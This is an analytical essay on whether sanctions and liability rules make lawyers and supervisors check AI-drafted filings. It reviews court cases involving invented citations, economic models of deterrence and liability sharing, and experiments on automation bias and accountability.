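Repeat offenders are more direct evidence, because a penalty did not prevent their next error. The best known are the lawyers in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation suit by an executive of the voting machine company Dominion against Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow.

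In February 2025 Lindell's lawyers filed a brief containing "nearly thirty defective citations" (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025). One of the lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff, eventually admitted that he had used AI to draft it and said he had delegated the citation check. The court fined him and his colleague Jennifer DeMaster $3,000 each, which it considered the least severe penalty that would deter them.

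In March 2026 the judge found that a new filing had miscited a case and wrongly presented it as binding. In an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, she wrote that her earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact" and proposed a further $5,000 sanction. *Mike Lindell's Atty Sanctioned Again For False Case Citation* (Keckley, 2026) reports that she sanctioned Lindell's attorney again in May, although he said that the new mistake was human error, not AI.

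If he was right, the first fine may have changed how the lawyers used AI without making them check their citations. One bad citation is also a much smaller failure than thirty, though the two filings may not be comparable.

The case of Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, is less ambiguous. He was fined $5,000 in April 2026 for filing AI-invented citations a second time, and could not give "any valid reason" for not verifying them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). He had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950.

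Cases like these show that a fine sometimes fails, but not how often. A lawyer who paid one fine and has checked every citation since will not appear on Charlotin's list again. To learn how well fines work on the people who receive them, a researcher would need to compare the later filings of all sanctioned lawyers with those of similar lawyers who had not been sanctioned. Both examples concern lawyers answering for their own filings, so they provide little evidence about supervisors.

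### What large firms changed

Large firms have more to spend on checking, but some have still filed invented cases. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing full of AI errors, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Buchalter, another US firm, told a court after a similar error that it already blocked certain unauthorised AI products on its computers. It promised more training, wrote off or repaid the client's fees for the brief, and offered to cover the other side's costs from the citations.

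These failures show that resources and technical controls are not enough to prevent every error. Large firms file many briefs, though, and nobody has compared their error rates with those of small firms, so the failures do not establish that large firms are careless.

The most detailed account of what a firm did wrong, and then changed, comes from McGuireWoods in *Ringer v. Bank of America*, though the errors may not have involved AI. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in Georgia asked the bank's lawyer, Danny Patterson, to explain a series of inaccurate citations and quotations. Patterson (2025), in *Defendant's Counsel's Response to Order to Show Cause*, swore that he had used no AI. He blamed a working document in which he had mixed quotations with his own notes, and he never checked the citations. He did not ask for help because he had joined the firm only two months before writing the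 brief, was busy with other cases and wanted to make a good impression.

A more senior lawyer with authority over Patterson's work did review the brief, but Patterson described the edits as "principally stylistic". The reviewer missed every error, because reading a brief for style does not involve opening the cases it cites. A supervisor who reviewed an AI-drafted brief in the same way would miss the same kinds of errors.

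Patterson said he now used a checklist and compared every quotation with its source, and that he and a paralegal had set up a two-tier review of citations. The firm took him off all client work and began to examine his earlier briefs. Its managing partner, Tracy Walker, then told the court in a sworn declaration that the firm had found "a pattern of errors" of the same kind and had asked to correct briefs in another case. TCPAWorld's *I apologize to the Court on behalf of my firm* (2026), a hostile blog post by a competing lawyer, quotes this passage of the declaration and reports Walker's assurance that people would check all citations manually from then on.

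This is reasonable evidence that the threat of a sanction can change how a firm supervises, but weaker evidence that the work improved. Patterson and Walker were trying to persuade a judge to be lenient, and they described new procedures, not results. Nobody outside the firm has reported whether its later briefs contain fewer errors.

In *Ringer v. Bank of America, N.A.*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ordered Patterson to pay $1,500. She also required a supervising lawyer to co-sign every paper if he stayed on the case, and an experienced assistant to check his citations. She did not fine the senior lawyer who had reviewed the brief, but the co-signing requirement would make a supervisor personally answerable for Patterson's future papers.

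### Would larger fines help?

Judges have often responded to repeated errors with larger penalties. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana that justified this by saying that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Criminologists would doubt that larger penalties deter much better. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, Daniel Nagin concluded that there was far more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment, and especially of the chance of getting caught, than for that of severe punishment.

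The chance of getting caught over a bad citation may be low. McGuireWoods found errors in another case only when it went looking after a judge had questioned one brief. Supervisors run an even smaller risk (the senior lawyer in *Ringer* paid nothing), because a court must first notice the error and then ask who was overseeing the author.

This research may not apply fully to lawyers, for two reasons. Most of it concerns crimes that people choose to commit, whereas a lawyer who trusts a chatbot may not realise there is a risk to weigh. The fine is also often the smallest part of the punishment. Patterson lost all his client work, at least for a time, and Walker said the errors went to the heart of the firm's reputation (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

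*Coomer* also fits poorly with the view that the certainty of being caught is what matters. After the first sanction, Lindell's lawyers had good reason to expect the judge to look closely at their citations, and they still got one wrong. Greater certainty may have the most effect on lawyers who have never been in trouble and assume that nobody will check.

Courts could raise that certainty by screening citations automatically when a lawyer files a brief. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest this in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* and report that an AI agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught every non-existent citation in their test. In the full study, though, most of the passages it flagged were correct, so a clerk would have to review the results. It also missed about one in six misstatements of what a real decision said. Screening could therefore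 make lawyers confirm that the cases they cite exist without making them read those cases.

### Do published sanctions teach other lawyers?

Courts also hope to influence lawyers outside the case. The judge in *Ringer* sent her order for publication because this "adds general deterrent value". In *Lifetime Well*, Judge Kearney wanted Jeffrey Goldin's new AI policy to serve as a "lesson" to other intellectual property lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law.

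The evidence so far gives little sign that sanctions have made lawyers check AI output more carefully. Publicity about them plausibly could, since a lawyer who has never heard of an invented citation has no reason to look for one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. The sanctions received wide publicity in June 2023, but Vaquill's count of such incidents involving American lawyers was about fifty times higher in 2025 than in 2023. Growing AI use could account for much of that increase. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, the problem has also persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

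Patterson said in his declaration that he had known the risks of AI research and had deliberately avoided it. If so, he had learned to distrust chatbots, but he still filed a brief without checking a single citation. Publicity about AI may teach lawyers to avoid a tool more readily than it teaches them to check their work.

### The study that would settle it

Better records of sanctions would help a little. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would improve the count of errors that courts punish, but would leave out errors that nobody notices.

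Researchers would instead have to check a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. This is feasible. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that creditors in Los Angeles had won by default and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted judgment.

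A study of supervisory liability could sample filings from before and after courts began to sanction supervisors, and check whether errors fell faster in those courts than in courts that had not yet done so. It could also look at lawyers who practise alone and so have no supervisor. If their filings improved just as much, something other than the sanctions was probably responsible, such as better AI. The sample should include briefs from before 2022, because people also make citation errors without AI. Liu and colleagues' agent found more than ten such errors in old appeal briefs.

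If 1% of filings contained an invented case, researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%, and more if filings from the same firm tended to be similar. Software could check the citations first, but people would have to read some of the cited decisions to find real cases that a brief had misdescribed.

Courts with the worst problems may be the first to punish supervisors, which could bias comparisons between courts. A court could avoid this bias by running an experiment. It could announce that it will audit one in twenty filings from every firm, then randomly choose half of the firms and warn them that supervising lawyers will be held responsible for any errors along with the signer. Every firm would face the same chance of getting caught, so a difference in errors between the two halves would be due to the threat to supervisors.

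## When should liability lead a supervisor to check, in theory?

In the standard economic account of deterrence, a supervisor checks a piece of work when the check costs less than the penalty they can expect to avoid by doing it. Some invented numbers illustrate roughly how large the penalty has to be, and why even a very large one can fail to prompt a check.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an associate gives a partner a brief that has a 5% chance of containing an AI error the associate missed. If the error gets through, it does $100,000 of harm, mostly to the client. Checking the brief takes $500 worth of the partner's time and catches 90% of errors.

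On average, the check prevents 5% × 90% × $100,000 = $4,500 of harm, nine times its cost. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of an error fell below about 0.56%.

The partner's own incentive depends on what the partner would lose. If courts imposed the $1,001 fine from *Hill v. Workday* for half of the errors that get through, the check would save the partner an average of 5% × 90% × 50% × $1,001, or about $22.50. A partner who cared only about the fine would not spend $500 on checking unless each penalty cost more than about $22,000. Lost clients, a damaged reputation or the firm's own discipline could add up to that much, and for many partners they probably matter more than the fine.

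Courts could also raise the penalty to make up for the errors they miss. When a firm sometimes escapes liability, the usual rule is to charge it the harm divided by the chance of being found liable (Polinsky and Shavell 1993, *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*). Here that would be $200,000, about 200 times the fine in *Hill*.

Other people benefit from a check too, which widens the gap. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a company that verifies AI output generates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use, but pays the whole cost. Companies therefore verify too little whenever liability is imperfect, and strict liability (liability regardless of fault) or compulsory insurance would lead them to verify more.

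A managing partner who never sees the brief faces a different decision, such as whether to pay a paralegal to check every citation before filing. The value of that check depends on how many errors earlier checks have caught. If the first partner's check removes 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of briefs still contain one. A second check of the same quality would cost $500 and prevent $450 of harm, so it would not be worth doing. In theory, then, managers at every level don't all need to check the same work. But if each assumes that someone else has checked, the error rate stays at 5%.

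### When the supervisor misjudges the AI

Automation bias can make errors seem rarer to the partner than they are. Suppose the partner would have to pay the full $100,000 but believes that only 0.5% of briefs contain an error. The check then seems worth $450, so the partner skips it and loses an average of $4,000 net per brief.

A penalty above about $111,000 could persuade this partner to check, but the more a partner underestimates the error rate, the larger the penalty must be. A partner who put the rate at 0.05% would need to face more than $1.1 million. If Lenden Webb, the lawyer fined in *Hill*, fully believed his sales representative's assurance about the AI tool, he would have expected no penalty, whatever the size of the fine. A penalty large enough to persuade an overconfident partner would also exceed the actual harm, so a colleague who judged the risk correctly might check too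 much or give up a useful tool.

Experience corrects a belief like this slowly. A partner who carefully checks 20 briefs, when 5% contain an error, still has about a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the partner then stops checking, they will learn of later errors only when a judge or an opponent finds one. A firm that checked 200 briefs would expect to find about nine errors, compared with one if the partner's estimate were right, and could tell its partners. Liability can give someone a reason to collect this information, but it does not change the belief directly.

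### Should the AI's maker share the liability?

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, built this kind of overconfidence into a formal model. A single company sells a predictive AI and chooses its accuracy and price. The user then decides how much effort to put into their own judgment. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer, and a doctor considers whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment. If the prediction is wrong and the doctor goes ahead with the treatment, it harms the patient, and the law divides the cost of that harm between the doctor and the company. Both can afford to pay. Courts cannot observe the doctor's effort, so they cannot make liability depend on it.

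The user adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it seems to save:

marginal cost of effort = α × (1 − *q̃*) × (1 − *v*) × *c*

Here α is the user's share of the liability, *q̃* is how accurate the user believes the AI to be, and *c* is the harm. The term 1 − *v* is the chance that the treatment would bring no benefit even if the prediction were right, and effort can reveal when this is the case. The best level of effort follows the same formula with α equal to 1 and the AI's true accuracy in place of *q̃*. A user therefore makes too little effort if they bear only part of the harm or if they overrate the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time but the user believes it is right 99.5% of the time, effort seems only a tenth as valuable as it is.

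Without this bias, the best rule is to make the user fully liable. Although the company never pays damages, it still invests in accuracy because a user who is liable for harm will pay more for a better prediction.

When users have this bias, they take too little care even when they are fully liable. The company also invests the wrong amount in accuracy, because customers misjudge what they are buying. It invests too much if they overestimate the value of each improvement, and too little if they underestimate it. Moving some of the liability to the company can correct this, but it also gives users less to lose. In the model, users take more care overall only if the company responds by making the AI less accurate and they notice and compensate. Sharing liability can therefore be better in the model, but whether it is depends on the tool and on how its users perceive it. Obidzinski and Oytana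 acknowledge that policymakers would find it hard to work out the right split.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives a reason to make the AI company pay even when users have no bias. In its model, an expert, such as a lawyer deciding whether to take a case to trial, gets a recommendation from an AI. When the AI hallucinates, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. Customers know how good the technology is in general, but they cannot see how much a particular company has invested in improving its product.

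If the expert (the "operator") is liable, they check exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the company invests nothing in improvements, because it cannot charge for ones that nobody can see. If the company is liable, it invests, but this distorts the expert's decisions. In high-risk work, an expert with little reputation at stake follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it gets the expert to check. When the formulas are worked through with De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative values, an expert who bears the harm ignores the AI if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks it between 14% and 89%, and follows it unchecked above that. Charging the company becomes the better rule at about 65%, even though the expert would still have good reason to check at that point. These percentages depend on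 invented values, but the general pattern is that charging the company is better once the technology is accurate enough.

The two models differ mainly in what buyers know. Only in the first can unbiased users judge the AI's accuracy and pay for it. De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy were public, operator liability would give the best result in their model too. Independent tests of AI tools would therefore strengthen the case for holding users liable.

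They also consider a rule under which the expert escapes liability by proving that they checked, and find that it leads to too much checking. In low-risk work, an expert may check only to shift the blame, and this is more likely when the check is bad at catching errors. A supervisor who could avoid discipline by producing a signed checklist would be similarly tempted.

Neither model includes a manager above the user. Both treat a law firm's associate and partner as a single decision-maker, so they help decide whether users or AI companies should pay, but not who inside the firm should.

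### Charging the firm or the individual

*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains that if firms and their staff could bargain freely and all of them could pay, it would hardly matter whom the law held liable. A firm that paid for a partner's mistake could deduct the money from the partner's income, and a partner who expected to pay personally would demand a higher income. In practice, many people could never pay for the harm they might cause, and employment contracts cannot fully make up for that.

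Limited personal wealth is one reason to hold the firm liable. A person who can lose only their savings has too little reason to prevent a much larger harm. A partner might be able to cover $100,000 in damages, but a new clerk probably could not.

The firm also has more control over the conditions of work. It decides how many briefs a partner supervises, how tight the deadlines are and which AI tools staff may use. These decisions affect both the cost of a check and the chance of an error. A check that costs $500 in a quiet week costs much more when it means neglecting another client, and a better tool reduces the 5% chance of an error. Kraakman lists the ability to reorganise work among the reasons for making firms liable. He adds that outsiders may struggle to tell which of many employees caused a harm, while the firm may be able to find out.

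But a liable firm still has to get its staff to take care. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an employee has a 4% chance of causing a $500,000 accident if careless and a 1% chance if careful. Being careful costs the employee $2,000 and reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile overall. But the worst the firm can do is withhold about $32,000 in wages. Cutting the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee takes no care.

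If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, the employee has more than $130,000 at stake and takes care. The state can collect more than the firm could because it can threaten to jail people who do not pay.

| Per employee, per year | Only the firm is liable | Firm liable for $500,000, employee for $100,000 | Firm liable for $400,000, employee for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employee take care? | No | Yes | Yes |
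| Expected wages | $30,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Firm's expected liability | $20,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Firm's total cost | $50,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |

The firm is better off when its employees face fines, even though it has to pay them more for the risk. Polinsky and Shavell prefer the last column because the firm and the employee together pay exactly the harm done. In the middle column, their combined payments exceed the harm, and the firm's prices would be too high.

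They also argue that employees should pay only if they were careless, while the firm should pay either way. Employees have a stronger reason to take care if doing so lets them avoid the penalty entirely. In their example, a fine on every employee who has an accident would have to exceed $34,000 to make employees take care. If employees lost wages and paid the fine only when they had been careless, just over $18,000 would be enough.

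This combination resembles the existing law for lawyers, which pairs *respondeat superior* for the firm with Rule 5.1 for the supervisor, though the fines are much smaller than in the example. The argument also depends on courts being able to tell who was careful. If they sometimes punish careful people by mistake, supervisors may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work, possibly including work done with AI.

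The example also assumes that the firm cannot observe how careful its employees are. If its research database showed whether a partner had opened the cited cases, the firm could reward checking directly and would need less help from a court.

### Insurance and indemnity

A supervisor may not end up paying a personal penalty, because the firm can indemnify its staff (reimburse their fines and legal costs) or an insurer can pay. Even the $22.50 incentive then disappears, unless the firm disciplines the supervisor or the insurer charges more for people who do not check.

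Such protection is common for corporate managers. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) cites a 2002 survey in which 98% of US firms with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for their directors and officers. State laws forbid this insurance from covering wilful crimes, but failing to check a brief would rarely count as one. According to Kraakman, well-funded firms invariably protect their managers through insurance or indemnity, so the managers' personal liability mainly helps victims of firms that cannot pay.

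Judges can try to block reimbursement, as the judge in *Hill* did. Webb owned his firm, so the order probably made little difference to him, but a similar one could matter to a salaried supervisor.

Mullin and Snyder conclude that banning indemnity altogether is usually inefficient. They modelled a crime that benefits the firm and that an employee commits only because the firm rewards it. Courts in the model sometimes convict innocent firms by mistake, so a ban makes employment riskier for honest staff too, and honest firms bear relatively more of the extra cost than criminal ones. The exception to their conclusion is when prosecutors need an employee's help, because an employee whose fine the firm will reimburse has little to gain from a deal.

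Most AI errors are accidents that a firm would prefer to avoid, so the model fits them poorly. It fits better when a firm saves money by giving supervisors no time to check. In that case, a partner who had to pay their own fine would have a reason to tell the court about the workload.

Polinsky and Shavell would let employees buy insurance or accept indemnity as long as the employee's liability and the firm's add up to the harm. Whoever buys the protection then weighs the benefit of less risk against the losses from less care. When penalties are far below the harm, as in the opening example, that condition isn't met, and the client bears part of the losses caused by the weaker incentive to take care.

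### Could the firm answer alone?

AI may eventually lead the law to stop basing a firm's liability on an individual's fault. Petrin argues that as AI systems act more independently, harm becomes harder to trace to something a particular person did or failed to do. If a firm's liability depends on finding such a person, the victim may get nothing. He would instead base liability on whether the organisation as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some US courts already attribute the combined acts or knowledge of several employees to the company.

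Petrin describes a long-term shift in which managers would become stewards, responsible for having suitable systems and controls in place. Their personal part in each decision would matter much less, and he leaves open whether they would remain personally liable. He accepts that the law still focuses mainly on individual judgment.

It is already hard to hold senior managers personally liable. Petrin explains that directors and officers of companies incorporated in Delaware have generally been liable for poor oversight only if they "utterly" failed to set up controls or consciously failed to monitor them. Courts have recently been more open to claims about risks central to the business, but a manager who has adopted some AI policy may still see little personal risk in failing to enforce it.

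The main objection to holding only the firm liable is that firms act through people, who respond to their own incentives. A fine on a law firm gets the cases cited in a brief checked only if the firm changes somebody's pay, prospects, workload or instructions. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, even the harshest sanction the firm can impose is too weak.

Firm liability can also discourage a firm from looking for errors. Monitoring helps a firm prevent misconduct but also produces evidence that others can use against the firm, a problem that the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified and Kraakman describes. A law firm that audited its past briefs for invented cases could create a record for its opponents. Courts can reduce this problem by being more lenient with firms that look for errors and report them.

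Much harsher penalties on firms would not necessarily help either. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) examines penalties severe enough to destroy a firm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after a 2002 criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. In a large partnership, a partner who thinks a colleague's misconduct will probably destroy the firm has less to lose by misbehaving too. The firm may also monitor less if it cannot prevent every violation and a single one could ruin it. This argument does not apply to the modest fines that law firms have paid over AI errors, and Hamdani and Klement favour purely financial penalties.

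The objection is strongest when a firm cannot or does not pass its liability on to the people doing the work. A firm that measures how often its AI tools fail, gives supervisors time to check and considers checking in promotions could give them good incentives without a court fining them personally. If a firm does none of this, a personal penalty may be a supervisor's only reason to check, but it would have to be far larger than $1,001.

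## Does accountability make people check a machine more carefully?

Accountability has made people check a machine more carefully in some experiments but not in others. The economic models of liability assume that a person with enough to lose will check. Psychologists have tested part of that assumption by telling people they are responsible for a result, or will have to justify it, and then giving them a machine that is sometimes wrong. Other researchers have paid people to be accurate. Few of these experiments involved professionals, and none put anyone at risk of a real fine or lawsuit.

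### What people miss when a machine helps them

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much people rely on an imperfect machine in the first place. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

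Skitka told the students that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that their other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of six occasions, although the instruments that contradicted it were on the same screen. Only one student never followed wrong advice, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

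These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed 81%. They still failed to check, so correcting people's beliefs about a tool may not be enough. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation does not show that the feeling caused the errors.

The students with the aid still did better overall because it was right most of the time. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. A manager who counted only the errors the aid caused might have banned it, and the students would then have made more mistakes.

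### Does a second person help?

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other was the co-pilot. Both were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs did no better on either kind of error than the students working alone.

Skitka also tried three remedies. One group was told that they *must* verify every recommendation, rather than that they could, and another saw the word "Verify" next to each recommendation. Neither measure had a significant effect. A third group was told to verify and also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. That group followed wrong advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but missed just as many unannounced events.

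This is discouraging for supervisors, because telling staff to check is the easiest thing they can do. Explaining to staff how the tool fails seems to work better than telling them to check, at least when the machine gives bad advice. It may do little to help them notice omissions, such as a relevant precedent missing from an AI-drafted brief.

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these failures mainly by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine usually handles well, and more to those nobody else will do. They found the problem in both experts and novices, and in both individuals and teams, and practice did not eliminate it.

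They also described three reasons why people follow a machine's advice without checking it:

- People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort.
- They often credit the machine with better analysis than their own.
- They feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, much as they do when they share one with a colleague.

The last of these may explain why the co-pilots were so little help. A co-pilot can catch errors, but also gives the pilot someone else to rely on. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

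Law firms often have the same arrangement, with an associate, a paralegal and a partner all reviewing a brief. A second reviewer may catch fewer errors when they expect the first check to have worked. But the co-pilots were equals rather than supervisors, and they also had arithmetic to do. A partner who reviews citations without distraction and has the authority to send the brief back might do better.

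### Making people answer for their work

If people check a machine less carefully because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a 2000 experiment with students who used an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

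The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for. Many associates already answer to a partner, but mainly for meeting deadlines and billing hours. Holding them more accountable for those things would give them a reason to check less.

Holding professional pilots accountable had less effect than holding students accountable. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of computerised aircraft flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, whether or not they were in the group held accountable.

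The experimenter's demand for accountability may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their work every day. The finding about felt accountability is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for it only after the experiment. Conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more, without one causing the other.

The pilots also often "remembered" seeing instrument readings that had not been there. Employees asked by a supervisor whether they checked something may likewise sincerely report a check that never happened. A record of which decisions an associate opened in a legal database would be better evidence.

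In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

Shah and Bliss's result is encouraging, but an aid that is wrong two times in five gives its users constant reminders to check. Staying alert is harder with a tool that is wrong once in fifty uses, and the result does not show whether accountability would help people do so.

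These experiments also last about an hour, usually with a researcher nearby. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, removed the researcher. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both their own scores and the automated partner's.

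The comparison does not isolate the effect of accountability, because people who think nobody is recording their results may not try. People who expected an interview also did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins pointed out that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. This matters for liability because a lawyer who reads about a sanction in January may use AI on hundreds of documents by the end of the year.

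### Feeling responsible without checking more

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) separated feeling responsible from checking. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, an AI dashboard scored ten applicants, and the participants chose five. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

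One group got basic instructions. A second was also told that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. The third was told that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would be questioned about their reasoning afterwards.

The third group felt more responsible. On a five-point scale measuring whether they had checked because they felt responsible, they scored 3.50, compared with 2.64 for the group given basic instructions. But they did not check significantly more than the basic group. In the first task, they opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages about applicants' qualifications, compared with 8.3 for the basic group and 15.2 for the group warned about errors.

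Even the warning did not lead to better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement, and the differences between them were not significant. The people who had been warned still rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group rated theirs. A supervisor who introduces a new review procedure could make the same mistake by taking the extra effort as proof that the work has improved.

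Participants who spent longer checking the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, whatever their instructions. The responsibility message failed because it did not get people to open those pages.

The study had about 30 people in each group, too few to rule out a small effect, and its participants were students with no career at stake. Still, the message was fairly close to what many workplace AI policies contain: a legal duty, a statement of who is responsible and notice that people will be questioned later. The warning was more useful because it told people that the machine made mistakes and that the evidence was in the details.

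### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

None of these experiments varied how much of the responsibility fell on the person. Liu and Wu varied this in a randomised experiment published in July 2026 as *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through an online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

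Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. The physician entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician moved on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise the answer before submitting it.

The control group received no instructions about responsibility. The other groups first read and acknowledged a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw a matching reminder before completing each case. The "full" group was told that the responsibility lay with the physician, and the "equal" group that physicians and developers shared it equally.

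The "dynamic" group had no fixed division of accountability. Its cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed and the physician had to decide whether to keep or change the original diagnosis.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Share correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 of 240 | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 143 of 240 | 0.596 | 0.193 |
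| Equal responsibility | 119 of 240 | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 172 of 240 | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Liu and Wu take this as a sign that liability alone may not overcome automation bias. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse than the control group to ten points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. The message may also have been redundant, since physicians normally assume that they are responsible for their own diagnoses.

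Equal responsibility seemed to reduce accuracy, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Physicians in this group were also much worse at judging how likely they were to be right. This result fits the economic argument that sharing liability with the AI's maker gives users less reason to take care, but it is too uncertain to settle whether real liability should be shared.

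The share of correct diagnoses was about 12 percentage points higher in the dynamic group than in the control group (confidence interval 4 to 21 points). The difference remains significant after correcting for pairwise comparisons between the groups.

It is less clear why the cues worked. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed their own diagnoses more often than those in the control and full-responsibility groups. The equal group did too, but its accuracy seemed to fall. Initial diagnoses were about equally accurate in every group, so the dynamic group was probably better at deciding when to follow the AI. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right on these cases, which would help test that explanation. They also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

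The content of the cues could have mattered as much as their timing. Timing is a plausible explanation because a reminder at the point of disagreement directs attention to the cases where somebody must be wrong, but the other two groups also saw a reminder in every case.

The study had only 24 physicians in each group, so a repeat could produce a considerably smaller effect. Nobody faced a complaint, a lawsuit or a harmed patient, and the participants knew which instructions they had received. Liu and Wu acknowledge that physicians might start to ignore the cues over time. The researchers specified the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data, but registered the experiment as a clinical trial only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low.

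The method also requires people to form their own view before they see the AI's. An associate who asks a chatbot for a first draft doesn't do this, so there may be no disagreement to trigger a reminder. A law firm could make disagreement possible by running the draft through a separate citation checker, or by asking the associate to name the leading cases before opening the AI tool. A reminder also won't appear if the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

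### Paying people to be accurate

Like liability, a bonus for accuracy gives people a personal stake in the result, though the two are not the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment than any of those above, with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

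The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small, and a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence from it, on top of £1.95 for the task. The workers may also have been trying their best already. Beck and colleagues think the task's difficulty may have limited accuracy more than a lack of effort did.

The kinds of error that workers caught support that view. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Noticing that a brief misdescribes a real case likewise takes legal knowledge. A larger fine cannot give a checker that knowledge, but it might lead a firm to assign the check to someone who has it.

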